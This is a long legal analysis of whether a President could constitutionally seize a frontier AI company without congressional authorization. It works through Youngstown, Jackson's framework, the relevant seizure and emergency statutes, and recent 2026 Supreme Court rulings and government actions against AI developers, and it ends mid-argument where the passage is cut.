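# Would the Current Supreme Court Let a President Seize an AI Company Without Congress?

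## What would the Court be asked to decide?

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the Supreme Court's leading decision on whether a President may take over private business without Congress. The Court held, 6–3, that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even though American troops were fighting in Korea and he believed a strike would cut off their supply of weapons. The decision is still the main obstacle to claims of inherent power, which is power a President draws directly from Article II of the Constitution, without an act of Congress.

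The few American companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier AI developers. During 2026 the federal government threatened these companies, restricted their products and talked of owning part of them, but it did not seize any. If a President seized one and claimed authority only from the Constitution, the current Court would have to decide whether *Youngstown* still governs.

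### The test case

The President signs an executive order directing the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of a frontier AI developer and run it. Congress has not declared war. According to the order's preamble, China is close to overtaking the United States in AI, the company's choices about what to build and whom to serve put the American lead at risk, and national defense requires immediate action. The order cites only the President's constitutional powers as legal authority. The company sues the Secretary.

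A drafter could take most of the wording from Truman's order seizing the steel companies, which FindLaw reproduces along with the opinions. Truman directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of whatever "plants, facilities, and other property" of the companies he thought necessary, to operate them, and to set the terms of employment. Managers kept their jobs but worked under Sawyer's instructions, and the companies kept paying dividends and debts unless he directed otherwise. A seizure of this kind leaves the owners their shares but takes away their control of the business.

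The most valuable thing to control in an AI company is the model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Whoever holds them can run, copy or change the model. The Secretary would also need the data centers where the company trains and runs its models. Developers rent much of that capacity from cloud providers, so the order might have to cover a second company's property. The order could also give the Secretary control of management decisions, including what to train next, who gets access and when a model goes on sale. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats such decision rights, together with custody of the systems, as the substance of "nationalization", and places formal seizure at the extreme end of a wide range of controls.

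Unlike a steel mill, model weights can be copied, so the government could take a copy and leave the company with the original, still in business. In the test case, however, the Secretary takes the original weights and takes over running the company.

The stipulation that the President relies on no statute is somewhat artificial, because a real administration would probably cite every law that might help, but it has a precedent. Truman's lawyers conceded that the government had not met the conditions of the two statutes that let a President take property. One was the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct some private production for national defense. The lawyers called its procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Because of that concession, the 1952 Court had to address the constitutional claim, and under the same stipulation the current Court would have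 to as well.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In December 1951 the United Steelworkers gave notice that its members would strike when their labor contracts expired at the end of the month. Federal mediators failed to settle the dispute. Truman then referred it to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body, but the board's report did not settle it either. On April 4, 1952, the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. Truman issued his order on April 8, a few hours before the strike was due to begin. Sawyer told the presidents of the steel companies to stay on as operating managers for the United States.

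Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and sent a second message twelve days later. Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and a trial judge ruled for them. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard argument on May 12 and ruled on June 2, less than eight weeks after the order.

The government argued that even a brief stoppage would endanger the nation and that the President had "inherent power" to prevent one. It based this claim on several provisions of Article II read together: the Vesting Clause, which gives the President "the executive Power"; the Commander in Chief Clause; and the duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed.

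Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to issue the order had to come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution. The government admitted that no statute granted it. Black found that the President's command of the armed forces did not grant it either, because the cases the government cited concerned commanders in a theater of war, while keeping labor disputes from halting production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers". He also rejected the executive power as a source, because executing laws differs from making them, and the President's only part in making them is to recommend and veto bills.

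Black then reasoned that Truman's order was structured like a statute. It gave reasons for a policy, proclaimed the policy as a rule of conduct and empowered an official to issue further regulations. Truman was carrying out his own policy in a manner he chose, and only Congress could adopt such a policy. Congress could have authorized the seizure. Earlier Presidents had seized businesses without congressional authorization, but in Black's view Congress had not lost its exclusive power to make law as a result.

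On this reasoning the AI company wins quickly, because the order in the test case has all of those parts. The government would naturally reply that Black was writing about a strike, and that a later Court could limit the steel decision to labor disputes, which would exclude an order aimed at a foreign rival. That reply has some force against what Black wrote about the Commander in Chief, because labor disputes are part of that holding. It is much weaker against his central point, which is that an order that sets policy for a company and authorizes an official to write rules for it is lawmaking, whatever prompted it.

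### Why Jackson's opinion became the working test

Black wrote the opinion of the Court, but every justice who voted with him also wrote separately. Felix Frankfurter joined him but considered the separation of powers more complicated and flexible than Black had suggested, and gave weight to long practice. William Douglas reasoned that the government must pay for property it seizes, and that only Congress can provide the money. Harold Burton relied on the procedures Congress had set for such emergencies, and left open what a President might do if an invasion or attack were imminent. Tom Clark agreed only with the result. He thought Presidents have extensive power in a grave emergency but must follow any methods Congress has prescribed. Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two colleagues would have upheld the seizure.

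The vote looks less lopsided when Clark's view and Burton's reservation are considered alongside the three dissents. Six justices agreed that Truman had acted unlawfully, but not all of them accepted that no emergency could ever justify a President in acting alone.

Robert Jackson wrote the opinion that lasted. He had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, and he began by admitting that advising a President had probably shaped his views more than the usual legal materials. He wrote that presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" depending on where Congress stands. He offered three categories, which he called somewhat over-simplified.

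1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The President's authority is then at its greatest, because it combines the President's own powers with everything Congress can delegate. Jackson cited *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which Roosevelt had banned arms sales to two South American countries at war, under a resolution of Congress.

2. Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. The President must rely on independent powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where authority may be shared or uncertain. His example was Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a court review their detention. The Constitution implies that someone may suspend it in certain circumstances without naming who. Lincoln acted first, and Congress ratified the step in 1863. Jackson expected cases of this sort to turn on the pressure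 of events more than on theory.

3. The President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Presidential power is then at "its lowest ebb": what remains is the President's own constitutional power minus whatever power Congress has over the matter. A court can uphold the President only by finding that Congress may not control the subject at all. Jackson pointed to Roosevelt's attempt to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which the Court had rejected in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

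The current Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in June 2026, so the last example now shows that a President can win even against the will of Congress if a majority of the justices decides that the power belongs to the President alone.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category of acts against Congress's will. Congress had set three statutory policies for seizing private property, and Truman had used none of them. In 1947, Congress had also voted down a proposal to allow emergency seizures in labor disputes. Which category the AI order falls into depends on what Congress has enacted about the control of private industry, and those laws may affect the result more than the text of Article II.

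Judges understandably came to prefer Jackson's scheme. Black's line between making law and executing it is hard to apply when agencies routinely write binding rules. Under Jackson's categories, a court can research what Congress did. The Supreme Court relied on them in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), about claims against Iran after the hostage crisis, and again in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), about the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem. In *Zivotofsky*, the President won against an act of Congress because the majority held that the President alone has the power to recognize foreign governments.

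Jackson also addressed the clauses the government would rely on today. He refused to read the Vesting Clause as "a grant in bulk of all conceivable executive power". He wrote that command of the army and navy did not make the President "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". But he was ready to give the widest latitude to presidential command of the armed forces when it is "turned against the outside world", and a government lawyer defending the AI order would certainly quote that passage. The passage would be hard to apply because, even if the order refers to China, it takes property from an American company in the United States.

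### The nine justices

The Court that would hear the case has the same members it had in the term that ended in mid-2026. Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* lists them by seniority.

| Justice | On the Court since | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| John Roberts (Chief Justice) | 2005 | George W. Bush |
| Clarence Thomas | 1991 | George H. W. Bush |
| Samuel Alito | 2006 | George W. Bush |
| Sonia Sotomayor | 2009 | Barack Obama |
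| Elena Kagan | 2010 | Barack Obama |
| Neil Gorsuch | 2017 | Donald Trump |
| Brett Kavanaugh | 2018 | Donald Trump |
| Amy Coney Barrett | 2020 | Donald Trump |
| Ketanji Brown Jackson | 2022 | Joe Biden |

Which President appointed a Justice is a weaker guide to that Justice's vote than it looks. Republican Presidents appointed six of the nine current Justices, and Trump appointed three of those six. But Roosevelt and Truman, both Democrats, had appointed every member of the Court that decided *Youngstown*, and two of Truman's four appointees, Burton and Clark, voted against him.

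For much of 2026 it was unclear whether Alito would stay for the current term. In an interview published on August 7, he said, "Obviously, I'm here for another term", as quoted in ABC News' *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court* (2026). Democrats won the Senate in November, but Alito told people close to him that he did not intend to retire immediately, according to a New York Times account excerpted in Political Wire's *Alito Will Not Retire From Supreme Court Immediately* (2026). A Democratic Senate could hold any later vacancy open, a possibility Roll Call's *Replacing Alito on the court?* (2026) raised before the election. If a case arose this winter and moved as fast as the steel case did, these justices would very likely decide it.

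### What the government did in 2026

The first confrontation was with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. A senior Pentagon official said the law would compel the company to allow military use "if they want to or not" (Michigan Public, 2026).

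Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguished two possible Pentagon demands: the existing model without the contractual limits on its use, or a model retrained to remove its built-in restrictions. Retraining would have interfered more with the company's control of its product. In either case, Anthropic would have kept its weights, premises and managers, and the government would have claimed authority from Congress, so a court would have had to decide what the statute authorized.

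That Friday, the government turned to other measures. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, reported that the President had told agencies to drop the company's products and that Hegseth was designating it a supply-chain risk, which could keep military vendors from working with it. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A blacklist is nearly the opposite of a seizure, since the government is refusing to deal with the company. Rozenshtein found the two threats hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic's technology as a danger to the military and the other treated it as indispensable.

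The June episode had a much larger practical effect. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis and called the order's breadth unprecedented. The government relaxed the controls at the end of the month, and Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 by July 1 (Bove, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*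 (Sobhan, 2026) reported that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The June order stopped a company from supplying a product, but the government did not take the product for itself or put an official in charge of the company. The order also suggests why a President might never need to attempt a seizure that would test the question in court. With one unpublished letter, apparently based on a statute, the government took two leading models off the market in an evening. However, such a letter cannot make the company build what the President wants.

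In the same month, on June 5, Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Within a month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly suggested that the government take a 5 percent stake in each of the leading AI companies (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*).

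*The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the administration already held stakes in 40 companies by November. The first was 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, bought in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, much of it money that Congress's CHIPS Act program had already promised Intel as grants. Klaassen sees these purchases as bids for control, but the companies agree to them, perhaps under pressure, and a holder of 9.9 percent cannot order a company to hand over its property. A partnership becomes the test case only if the company refuses and the President sends the Secretary anyway.

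The Cairo Review does not expect the government to seize an American AI developer soon. It considers a staged escalation, through mandatory reporting, conditions on release and closer military integration, more plausible than a sudden takeover. It lists a Chinese breakthrough among the events that could push the government further, and the President gives a similar reason in the test case.

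## Has Congress left the President any room?

The test case's place in Jackson's scheme depends on what Congress has enacted about taking over private industry. Several statutes are relevant, including one that Truman also declined to use.

### The plant-seizure law

The Selective Service Act of 1948, which set up a military draft, also allows a President to take over a factory (50 U.S.C. 3816). The President must first decide that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. The government then places an order with a company that can produce them. The company must put that order ahead of its other work and fill it on time, at a negotiated price or, if they can't agree, at a reasonable price the government sets. If the company refuses or fails, the President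 may take immediate possession of its plant, mine or other facility and have a federal agency run it. The owner is entitled to fair compensation.

The President in the test case has placed no order, so the company has refused nothing. A more careful administration could order a model for the Pentagon and wait for the company to refuse, much as Anthropic did in February. Even then, the section fits an AI developer badly. A court would have to decide whether model weights, or access to a model over the internet, count as articles or materials. A general-purpose model with millions of customers is hard to describe as bought exclusively for the armed forces, though a version built for classified networks might qualify. The section also lets the government run a seized facility only to produce the articles or materials it needs, whereas the President in the test case wants to direct the company's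 research and choose its customers.

The section therefore helps the company more than the government. It was the second of the two statutes whose conditions Truman's lawyers admitted they had not met, and Jackson counted that against him. The current Court would be considering the same provision, and again the President would not have used it.

Congress has passed other seizure laws. One lets the President, when the country is at war or war is imminent, take over plants that can make military supplies. Another, in the Communications Act, lets the President take over communications facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. A President could try to use either law by declaring that war with China was close, but the order in the test case contains no such finding.

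### The Defense Production Act

The DPA once contained a seizure power. Title II of the 1950 Act let the President requisition equipment, materials and facilities for national defense, with compensation, after finding that the need was immediate and that other ways of meeting it on fair terms had failed. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let Title II expire in 1953, along with the powers to control wages and prices, settle labor disputes and restrict consumer credit. Of the three surviving titles, Title I lets the government give orders, Title III authorizes loans, purchases and other incentives for companies, and Title VII contains definitions and general provisions, including the information-gathering power that the Biden administration used to make AI companies report on their training runs.

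Rozenshtein distinguishes three powers in Title I. The government can move its own orders to the front of a company's queue, which it does routinely. It can compel a company to accept a contract. It can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the President considers necessary for national defense. Officials used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have hardly tested this power. Rozenshtein relies on James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, who reports that some federal agencies believe they can force a company to accept contracts for products it does not ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant that authority clearly and did not. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a company reject an order for something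 it does not supply.

Government lawyers would probably start with the word "facilities". They could argue that if the President may allocate facilities on any conditions, he may allocate a developer's data centers to the Secretary of Commerce. The structure of the original Act is a good answer to this, because Congress put allocation in Title I and requisition in Title II, with separate conditions and a duty to pay. If allocation had already included taking possession, Title II would have been nearly pointless. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot meet defense needs without significantly disrupting the civilian market. Copper in wartime fits that description better than software that anyone with the weights can copy, although computing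 capacity might fit it quite well.

Title I, then, could still give a President considerable power over an AI company short of seizing it. An order assigning most of a developer's computing capacity to defense work would leave its managers in their jobs but with control over much less of the business. That order would raise a serious question about the statute, but it would not test whether a President can seize a company without Congress.

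Title I of the DPA appears to be in force in early December 2026, but it will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it again. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that the Act has had an expiry date since 1950, which Congress had most recently set at September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), bill text released in August for a stopgap funding measure, moved the date to December 11. The President signed the stopgap on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). In October the administration was still turning to DPA money, to raise refining output, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported.

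A lapse in the Defense Production Act would matter less than it sounds. The Act lapsed from October to November 2025, then Congress revived it. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, but work under existing ones continues, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. If the Act expired just before a seizure, the government would lose its most plausible statutory claim, but it would be odd to treat a missed deadline as proof that Congress had forbidden the seizure or lost interest in the subject.

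Congress has also been trying to narrow Title I. In April the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the DPA until 2031 but limit the priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could reduce the President's current discretion. The reduction might be small, because Presidents declare national emergencies themselves. The vote shows that members of both parties want limits, but it did not change the law, and the bill had no Senate companion in August.

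### Foreign threats and domestic property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the usual basis for economic sanctions, lets the President regulate transactions with a foreign link after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Its wording helps the government because the President may "direct and compel" the "use" or "transfer" of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The President could cite China as the threat and rely on the interest of a foreign investor such as Japan's SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI. On the boldest reading, SoftBank's shares would give it an interest in OpenAI's model weights, and the President could compel their transfer to the Secretary.

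That reading is uncomfortably broad. Shareholders ordinarily own shares in a company, not the company's assets. If a foreign shareholder were enough, nearly every large American corporation would be open to seizure whenever a President declared an emergency.

Congress has also dealt with permanent confiscation separately. The Trading with the Enemy Act, the wartime law that preceded IEEPA, let the President take title to foreign-owned property, and Congress left that power out of IEEPA in 1977. In 2001 it added a narrow version, which lets the President confiscate property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked from abroad, and only if the property belongs to a foreign person, organization or country that he finds took part. Congress would hardly have needed that clause if "compel" and "transfer" already allowed the government to take property permanently.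 An American AI developer with some foreign investors falls well outside it.

### Forbidden or merely unmentioned?

The company would argue that these statutes leave no room for seizures they don't authorize. Whenever Congress has let a President take control of private industry, it has specified the occasion, the kind of property and usually the compensation. In 1953 it let the broadest requisition power expire while renewing other parts of the same Act. It kept the plant-seizure section, which requires that the government place an order and the company refuse it. If a President could take possession whenever he thought it necessary, he would have no reason to comply with these limits.

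Congress has also considered the government's newer ways of gaining influence over companies. In June a Senate defense panel proposed limits on the Pentagon's purchases of equity stakes, along with an oversight board and briefings for Congress, as Williams (2026) reported in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*. Such proposals cannot by themselves place the seizure in Jackson's lowest category, but they make it harder to say that Congress has not thought about government control of private firms.

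The government would reply that none of these laws addresses the President's problem. Congress wrote the seizure provisions for factories that would not fill military orders. No member in 1948 was thinking about a private company whose product might decide a technological contest between great powers. A law about unfilled orders should not limit the President when the company has no order to fill. In *Dames & Moore*, the case about claims against Iran, the Court accepted that Congress cannot foresee every situation, and that its failure to grant a specific power does not necessarily mean it disapproves, especially in foreign policy and national security. The 1953 lapse is also weaker evidence than the 1947 vote that counted against Truman, because Congress was letting wartime controls expire as the Korean War ended.

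The two sides disagree about how to describe the subject. Congress has legislated many times on taking over private businesses for national defense, but very little on controlling advanced AI in a race with China. The first description seems better, mainly because the order sends a cabinet secretary to take over a company's property, which is a familiar step even though the reason for it is new. The DPA also covers services and critical technology, which weakens the claim that Congress legislated only for heavy industry.

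A court would therefore probably put the test case in the category of acts against the will of Congress, though with less confidence than Jackson had. Truman had declined to use a requisition statute that was in force, and he acted five years after Congress had refused him a similar power. Today's President could truthfully say that no statute offers a workable way to take over an AI developer, but the company would answer that Congress chose not to provide one.

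### Why the lawyers would add a statute

Outside the test case, government lawyers would almost certainly cite the DPA and IEEPA as well as Article II, and probably the plant-seizure section. They would lose little by adding these arguments, and a plausible statute moves the case toward the category in which presidential authority is greatest. Judges also prefer to decide cases on statutory grounds when they can, so a justice who wanted to uphold the seizure without endorsing a sweeping theory of presidential power would look for a statute that allowed it.

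Citing the plant-seizure section would carry some risk for the government, because it would draw attention to the conditions the government had not met. The claim would also have to survive *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which the Supreme Court struck down the President's emergency tariffs on February 20. That case is the current Court's most important decision on stretching an emergency statute.

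### What happened in the tariff case

Trump had declared two national emergencies soon after taking office, one over drugs coming in from Canada, Mexico and China and the other over trade deficits. He used the first to put a 25 percent duty on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods, and the second to put at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. He relied on IEEPA, which lets a President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Small businesses sued in two courts, and twelve states also sued in one of them.

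The Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion, but different groups of justices joined different parts of it.

| Subject of the part | Justices who joined Roberts |
|---|---|
| Facts of the case; Congress's power to tax | Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson |
| Major questions doctrine | Gorsuch, Barrett |
| The text of IEEPA and the precedents | Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson |
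| Closing summary | Gorsuch, Barrett |

Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

Six justices agreed on reasoning that starts with Article I of the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. A tariff is a tax on imports, and the government conceded that a President has no inherent power to impose one in peacetime, so the case depended on whether IEEPA authorized the tariffs. Roberts noted that the relevant provision contains nine verbs but does not mention tariffs or duties. He wrote that when Congress wants a President to set tariffs, it says so explicitly and limits the power, for example by capping the rate or duration. The government could not name any statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax, and no earlier President had found a tariff power in IEEPA.

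The part of the opinion with three votes relied on the major questions doctrine, the rule that the executive needs clear authority from Congress for actions of vast economic or political significance. The Court had used it to reject President Joe Biden's cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people. In each case an official had claimed a very large power based on general statutory language. Roberts thought the tariffs were larger still, citing the government's own figures of a $4 trillion reduction in the deficit and trade deals worth up to $15 trillion.

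The government had asked for exceptions to the major questions doctrine for emergency laws and foreign affairs. Roberts rejected both as applied to tariffs. On emergencies, he quoted Robert Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the doctrine was unnecessary because ordinary statutory interpretation led to the same result.

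### From tariffs to seizures

Commentators often compare *Learning Resources* with *Youngstown*. In both cases, six justices ruled that an emergency had not given the President a power that belonged to Congress. The comparison is partly fair, but *Learning Resources* is weaker authority against the seizure in the test case than it suggests. The government conceded that Presidents have no inherent peacetime tariff power before the Court could rule on the question. Even a unanimous ruling on tariffs would not have decided whether a President has inherent power to seize property, which is the whole dispute in the test case.

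The major questions doctrine does not help with that dispute either. It is a rule for interpreting statutes, so the Court would have nothing to apply it to if the President cited no statute. When only Congress can give a power, unclear authority is not enough and having none is worse. But the government would claim that the Constitution gives the President this power directly.

Article I also gives the taxing power specifically to Congress, and Roberts stressed that the framers had just fought a revolution partly over taxes imposed without their consent. No clause so plainly assigns the power to seize businesses. Congress can authorize seizures through its powers over commerce and the armed forces, and the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes property but does not specify which branch may take it. In the three-justice part of the opinion, the justices acknowledged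 that Presidents have some independent power in foreign affairs. When they rejected the exception for tariffs, they set aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs," a phrase that any lawyer defending the AI order would quote.

A lawful seizure would oblige the government to compensate the owners, and the leading AI developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. As Justice Douglas pointed out in 1952, only Congress can provide the money. A justice who joined Roberts in protecting Congress's control of taxes might well object to a President who commits the government to an expense of that size before going to Congress. This is an inference from the tariff opinion, which concerned money coming into the Treasury.

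The six-justice reading of IEEPA applies much more directly, and it would badly weaken the government's statutory claims. Just as Congress writes "duty" when it means tariffs, it writes "take immediate possession" when it means seizure, and that phrase appears in the plant-seizure section but not in Title I of the DPA or in IEEPA. Roberts also described IEEPA's verbs as tools for sanctioning foreign actors or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce, which leaves little room for taking over a domestic company because some of its shareholders live abroad. The same six justices called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow", so the government's best precedent for inferring congressional approval from related statutes is weaker than it was a year ago.

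If the Court applied the major questions doctrine, the seizure would have most of the features that worried Roberts: enormous stakes, no earlier use of either statute for this purpose, and general language rather than a specific grant of power. But, as Rozenshtein notes, Congress plainly meant the DPA to let the government direct private companies to some extent. An order for priority access to an existing model would be fairly easy to defend. The doctrine would be more likely to defeat demands that went further, and taking possession of the company is close to the most the government could demand.

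A statutory claim would probably fail, but that wouldn't settle the case. In the February tariff case, the Court only had to interpret IEEPA, because nobody defended the tariffs on any other basis. If the Court rejected claims under both the DPA and IEEPA in a seizure case, it would still have to decide whether Article II gave the President the power to seize the company.

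## Does the unitary executive theory give the President power over private companies?

The government's lawyers would probably begin an Article II defense of the seizure with the Vesting Clause, because the current Court has relied heavily on it. Under the unitary executive theory, the Clause gives the President all of the executive power, so he must control everyone who exercises any of it. Six of the nine justices adopted the core of the theory in June 2026, but that does not necessarily mean they would uphold the seizure.

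The unitary executive theory concerns the President's power over the officials who carry out the law, not over private companies. The legality of seizing an AI company without Congress depends on whether the President can act against a private company when there is no law to carry out. A justice could believe that the President may fire anyone who runs an agency, for any reason, and also that no agency may seize a company's servers without a statute.

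### What the Court held in *Slaughter*

The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law. Five commissioners run the agency for seven-year terms, and by statute a President could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which followed *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that upheld this protection for FTC commissioners.

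Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, ruled for the President. He reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the President alone, and that the officers who help him stay answerable to him only if he can remove them. By Roberts's account, when the First Congress set up the first departments in 1789, it treated removal as a power the President already had. He relied too on *Myers v. United States* (1926), about the firing of a postmaster. *Humphrey's Executor* had avoided *Myers* by describing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts answered that the agency writes binding rules, judges cases and sues for penalties, and that all of this is executive. If anything was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, he wrote, the Court overruled it.

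Chief Justice William Howard Taft, himself a former President, wrote *Myers*. Roberts quoted his explanation that vesting the executive power in the President was "essentially a grant of the power to execute the laws". The AI company's lawyers would rely heavily on that statement, because if the executive power is the power to execute laws, the President needs a law to execute, and the order in the test case names none.

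The rest of the opinion fits Taft's description. Every FTC activity that Roberts called executive is authorized by a statute. The agency defines unfair or deceptive practices because Congress told it to, and it collects penalties that Congress authorized. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. Black's 1952 opinion for the Court had made the same distinction between executing laws and making them.

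Taft's sentence carries limited weight here because he was explaining why a President may fire a postmaster, and neither he nor Roberts had to decide what a President may do without a statute. The word "essentially" also qualifies the sentence slightly, and the government would rely on that.

Roberts's statement that the Court had "no occasion today to define the bounds" of executive power, which government lawyers would also cite, helps them less than it seems to. Roberts was discussing bodies that might fall outside the President's control, such as the Federal Reserve and the Tax Court, and pointed out that Congress has also chartered the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University without giving them any executive power. He left open how far the President's command of officials extends, and did not address whether a President can act against private citizens without a statute. Thomas joined everything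 in the opinion except this part, probably because of the Federal Reserve, whose protection he would have struck down the same day.

At the end of the opinion, Roberts wrote that the President is "not all powerful—not by any means". He cited *Youngstown* and two other cases: *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), which held that the military could not try a civilian where the ordinary courts were open, and *United States v. Nixon* (1974), which ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over the Watergate tapes. Thomas joined this passage, so all six justices in the majority endorsed it. The citations are not binding, and a justice can cite *Youngstown* while intending to read it narrowly. But these justices had just overruled one of the best-known limits on presidential power, and they chose to cite *Youngstown* as a limit that remains.

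### Who gained from the theory in *Seila Law*

A private business brought one of the most important removal cases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, demanded documents from Seila Law, a California law firm that advised people in debt. The firm refused, arguing that the bureau was unconstitutional because it had a single director whom the President could not fire at will. In *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed, 5–4, that the director's protection from removal was invalid.

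Roberts wrote in that case that the "entire 'executive Power' belongs to the President alone". He explained that lesser officers wield the President's authority and must answer to him for it, although the quoted words could seem to authorize the seizure if read on their own. The majority objected to an official who could use "the coercive power of the state" against millions of people and companies while answering to no one. It put an elected President in charge of the director but gave the President no new authority over the businesses.

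*Seila Law* also contains an argument against the seizure. Roberts explained that the framers saw legislative power as a special threat to liberty, so they divided it between two chambers, but they gave executive power to one person to make it effective. If Black was right that an order like Truman's amounts to legislation, a President who issues one is exercising alone the power the framers most wanted to divide. Roberts did quote Alexander Hamilton's view that an energetic executive is essential to protection "against foreign attacks", which the government could cite in an AI case, but Hamilton's list also includes "the protection of property", which the company could cite.

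Some scholars reject even the narrower theory. Shane, in *SEILA LAW LCC v. CFPB and the Persistent Myths of Presidentialism*, calls the *Seila Law* decision the greatest success so far of a campaign based more on myth than on constitutional text, structure or history. He argues that concentrating so much administrative control in one person would have been an odd way for eighteenth-century lawmakers to protect liberty. The dispute matters a great deal to the agencies but less to the AI company, which can accept everything the Court has held about removal and still deny that the President may take its property.

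### The exception the Court made the same day

The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026) on the same day as *Slaughter* and ruled against the President, 5–4. In August 2025, Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. No President had ever fired a governor. A trial judge ordered that she stay in office while she sued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to lift that order. The Court refused, with Roberts joined by Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson.

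The Court ruled on narrow grounds. Federal law let a President remove a governor only "for cause", and Roberts relied on older decisions to read those words as requiring notice of the charges and a chance to reply. A social media post demanding that Cook resign did not meet that requirement. The majority also found the removal protection constitutional, because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept out of presidential control.

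*Cook* is mostly about central banking, and little of its history is likely to carry over to the company's case, but two smaller rulings in it are more useful. The majority rejected the government's argument that the President alone could judge whether he had cause, without court review. In a seizure case, the government would almost certainly make a similar claim about the President's finding that national defense required immediate action. Roberts also confirmed that a person can ask a court to stop a federal officer's unlawful act even when no statute creates a right to sue. The company would need to bring that kind of suit against the Secretary of Commerce.

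### Does executive power include more than carrying out laws?

The best constitutional argument for the seizure therefore has to go beyond the removal cases and rely on the residual-power reading of the Vesting Clause. Under this reading, the clause also gives the President powers the Constitution doesn't list, especially in foreign affairs and security.

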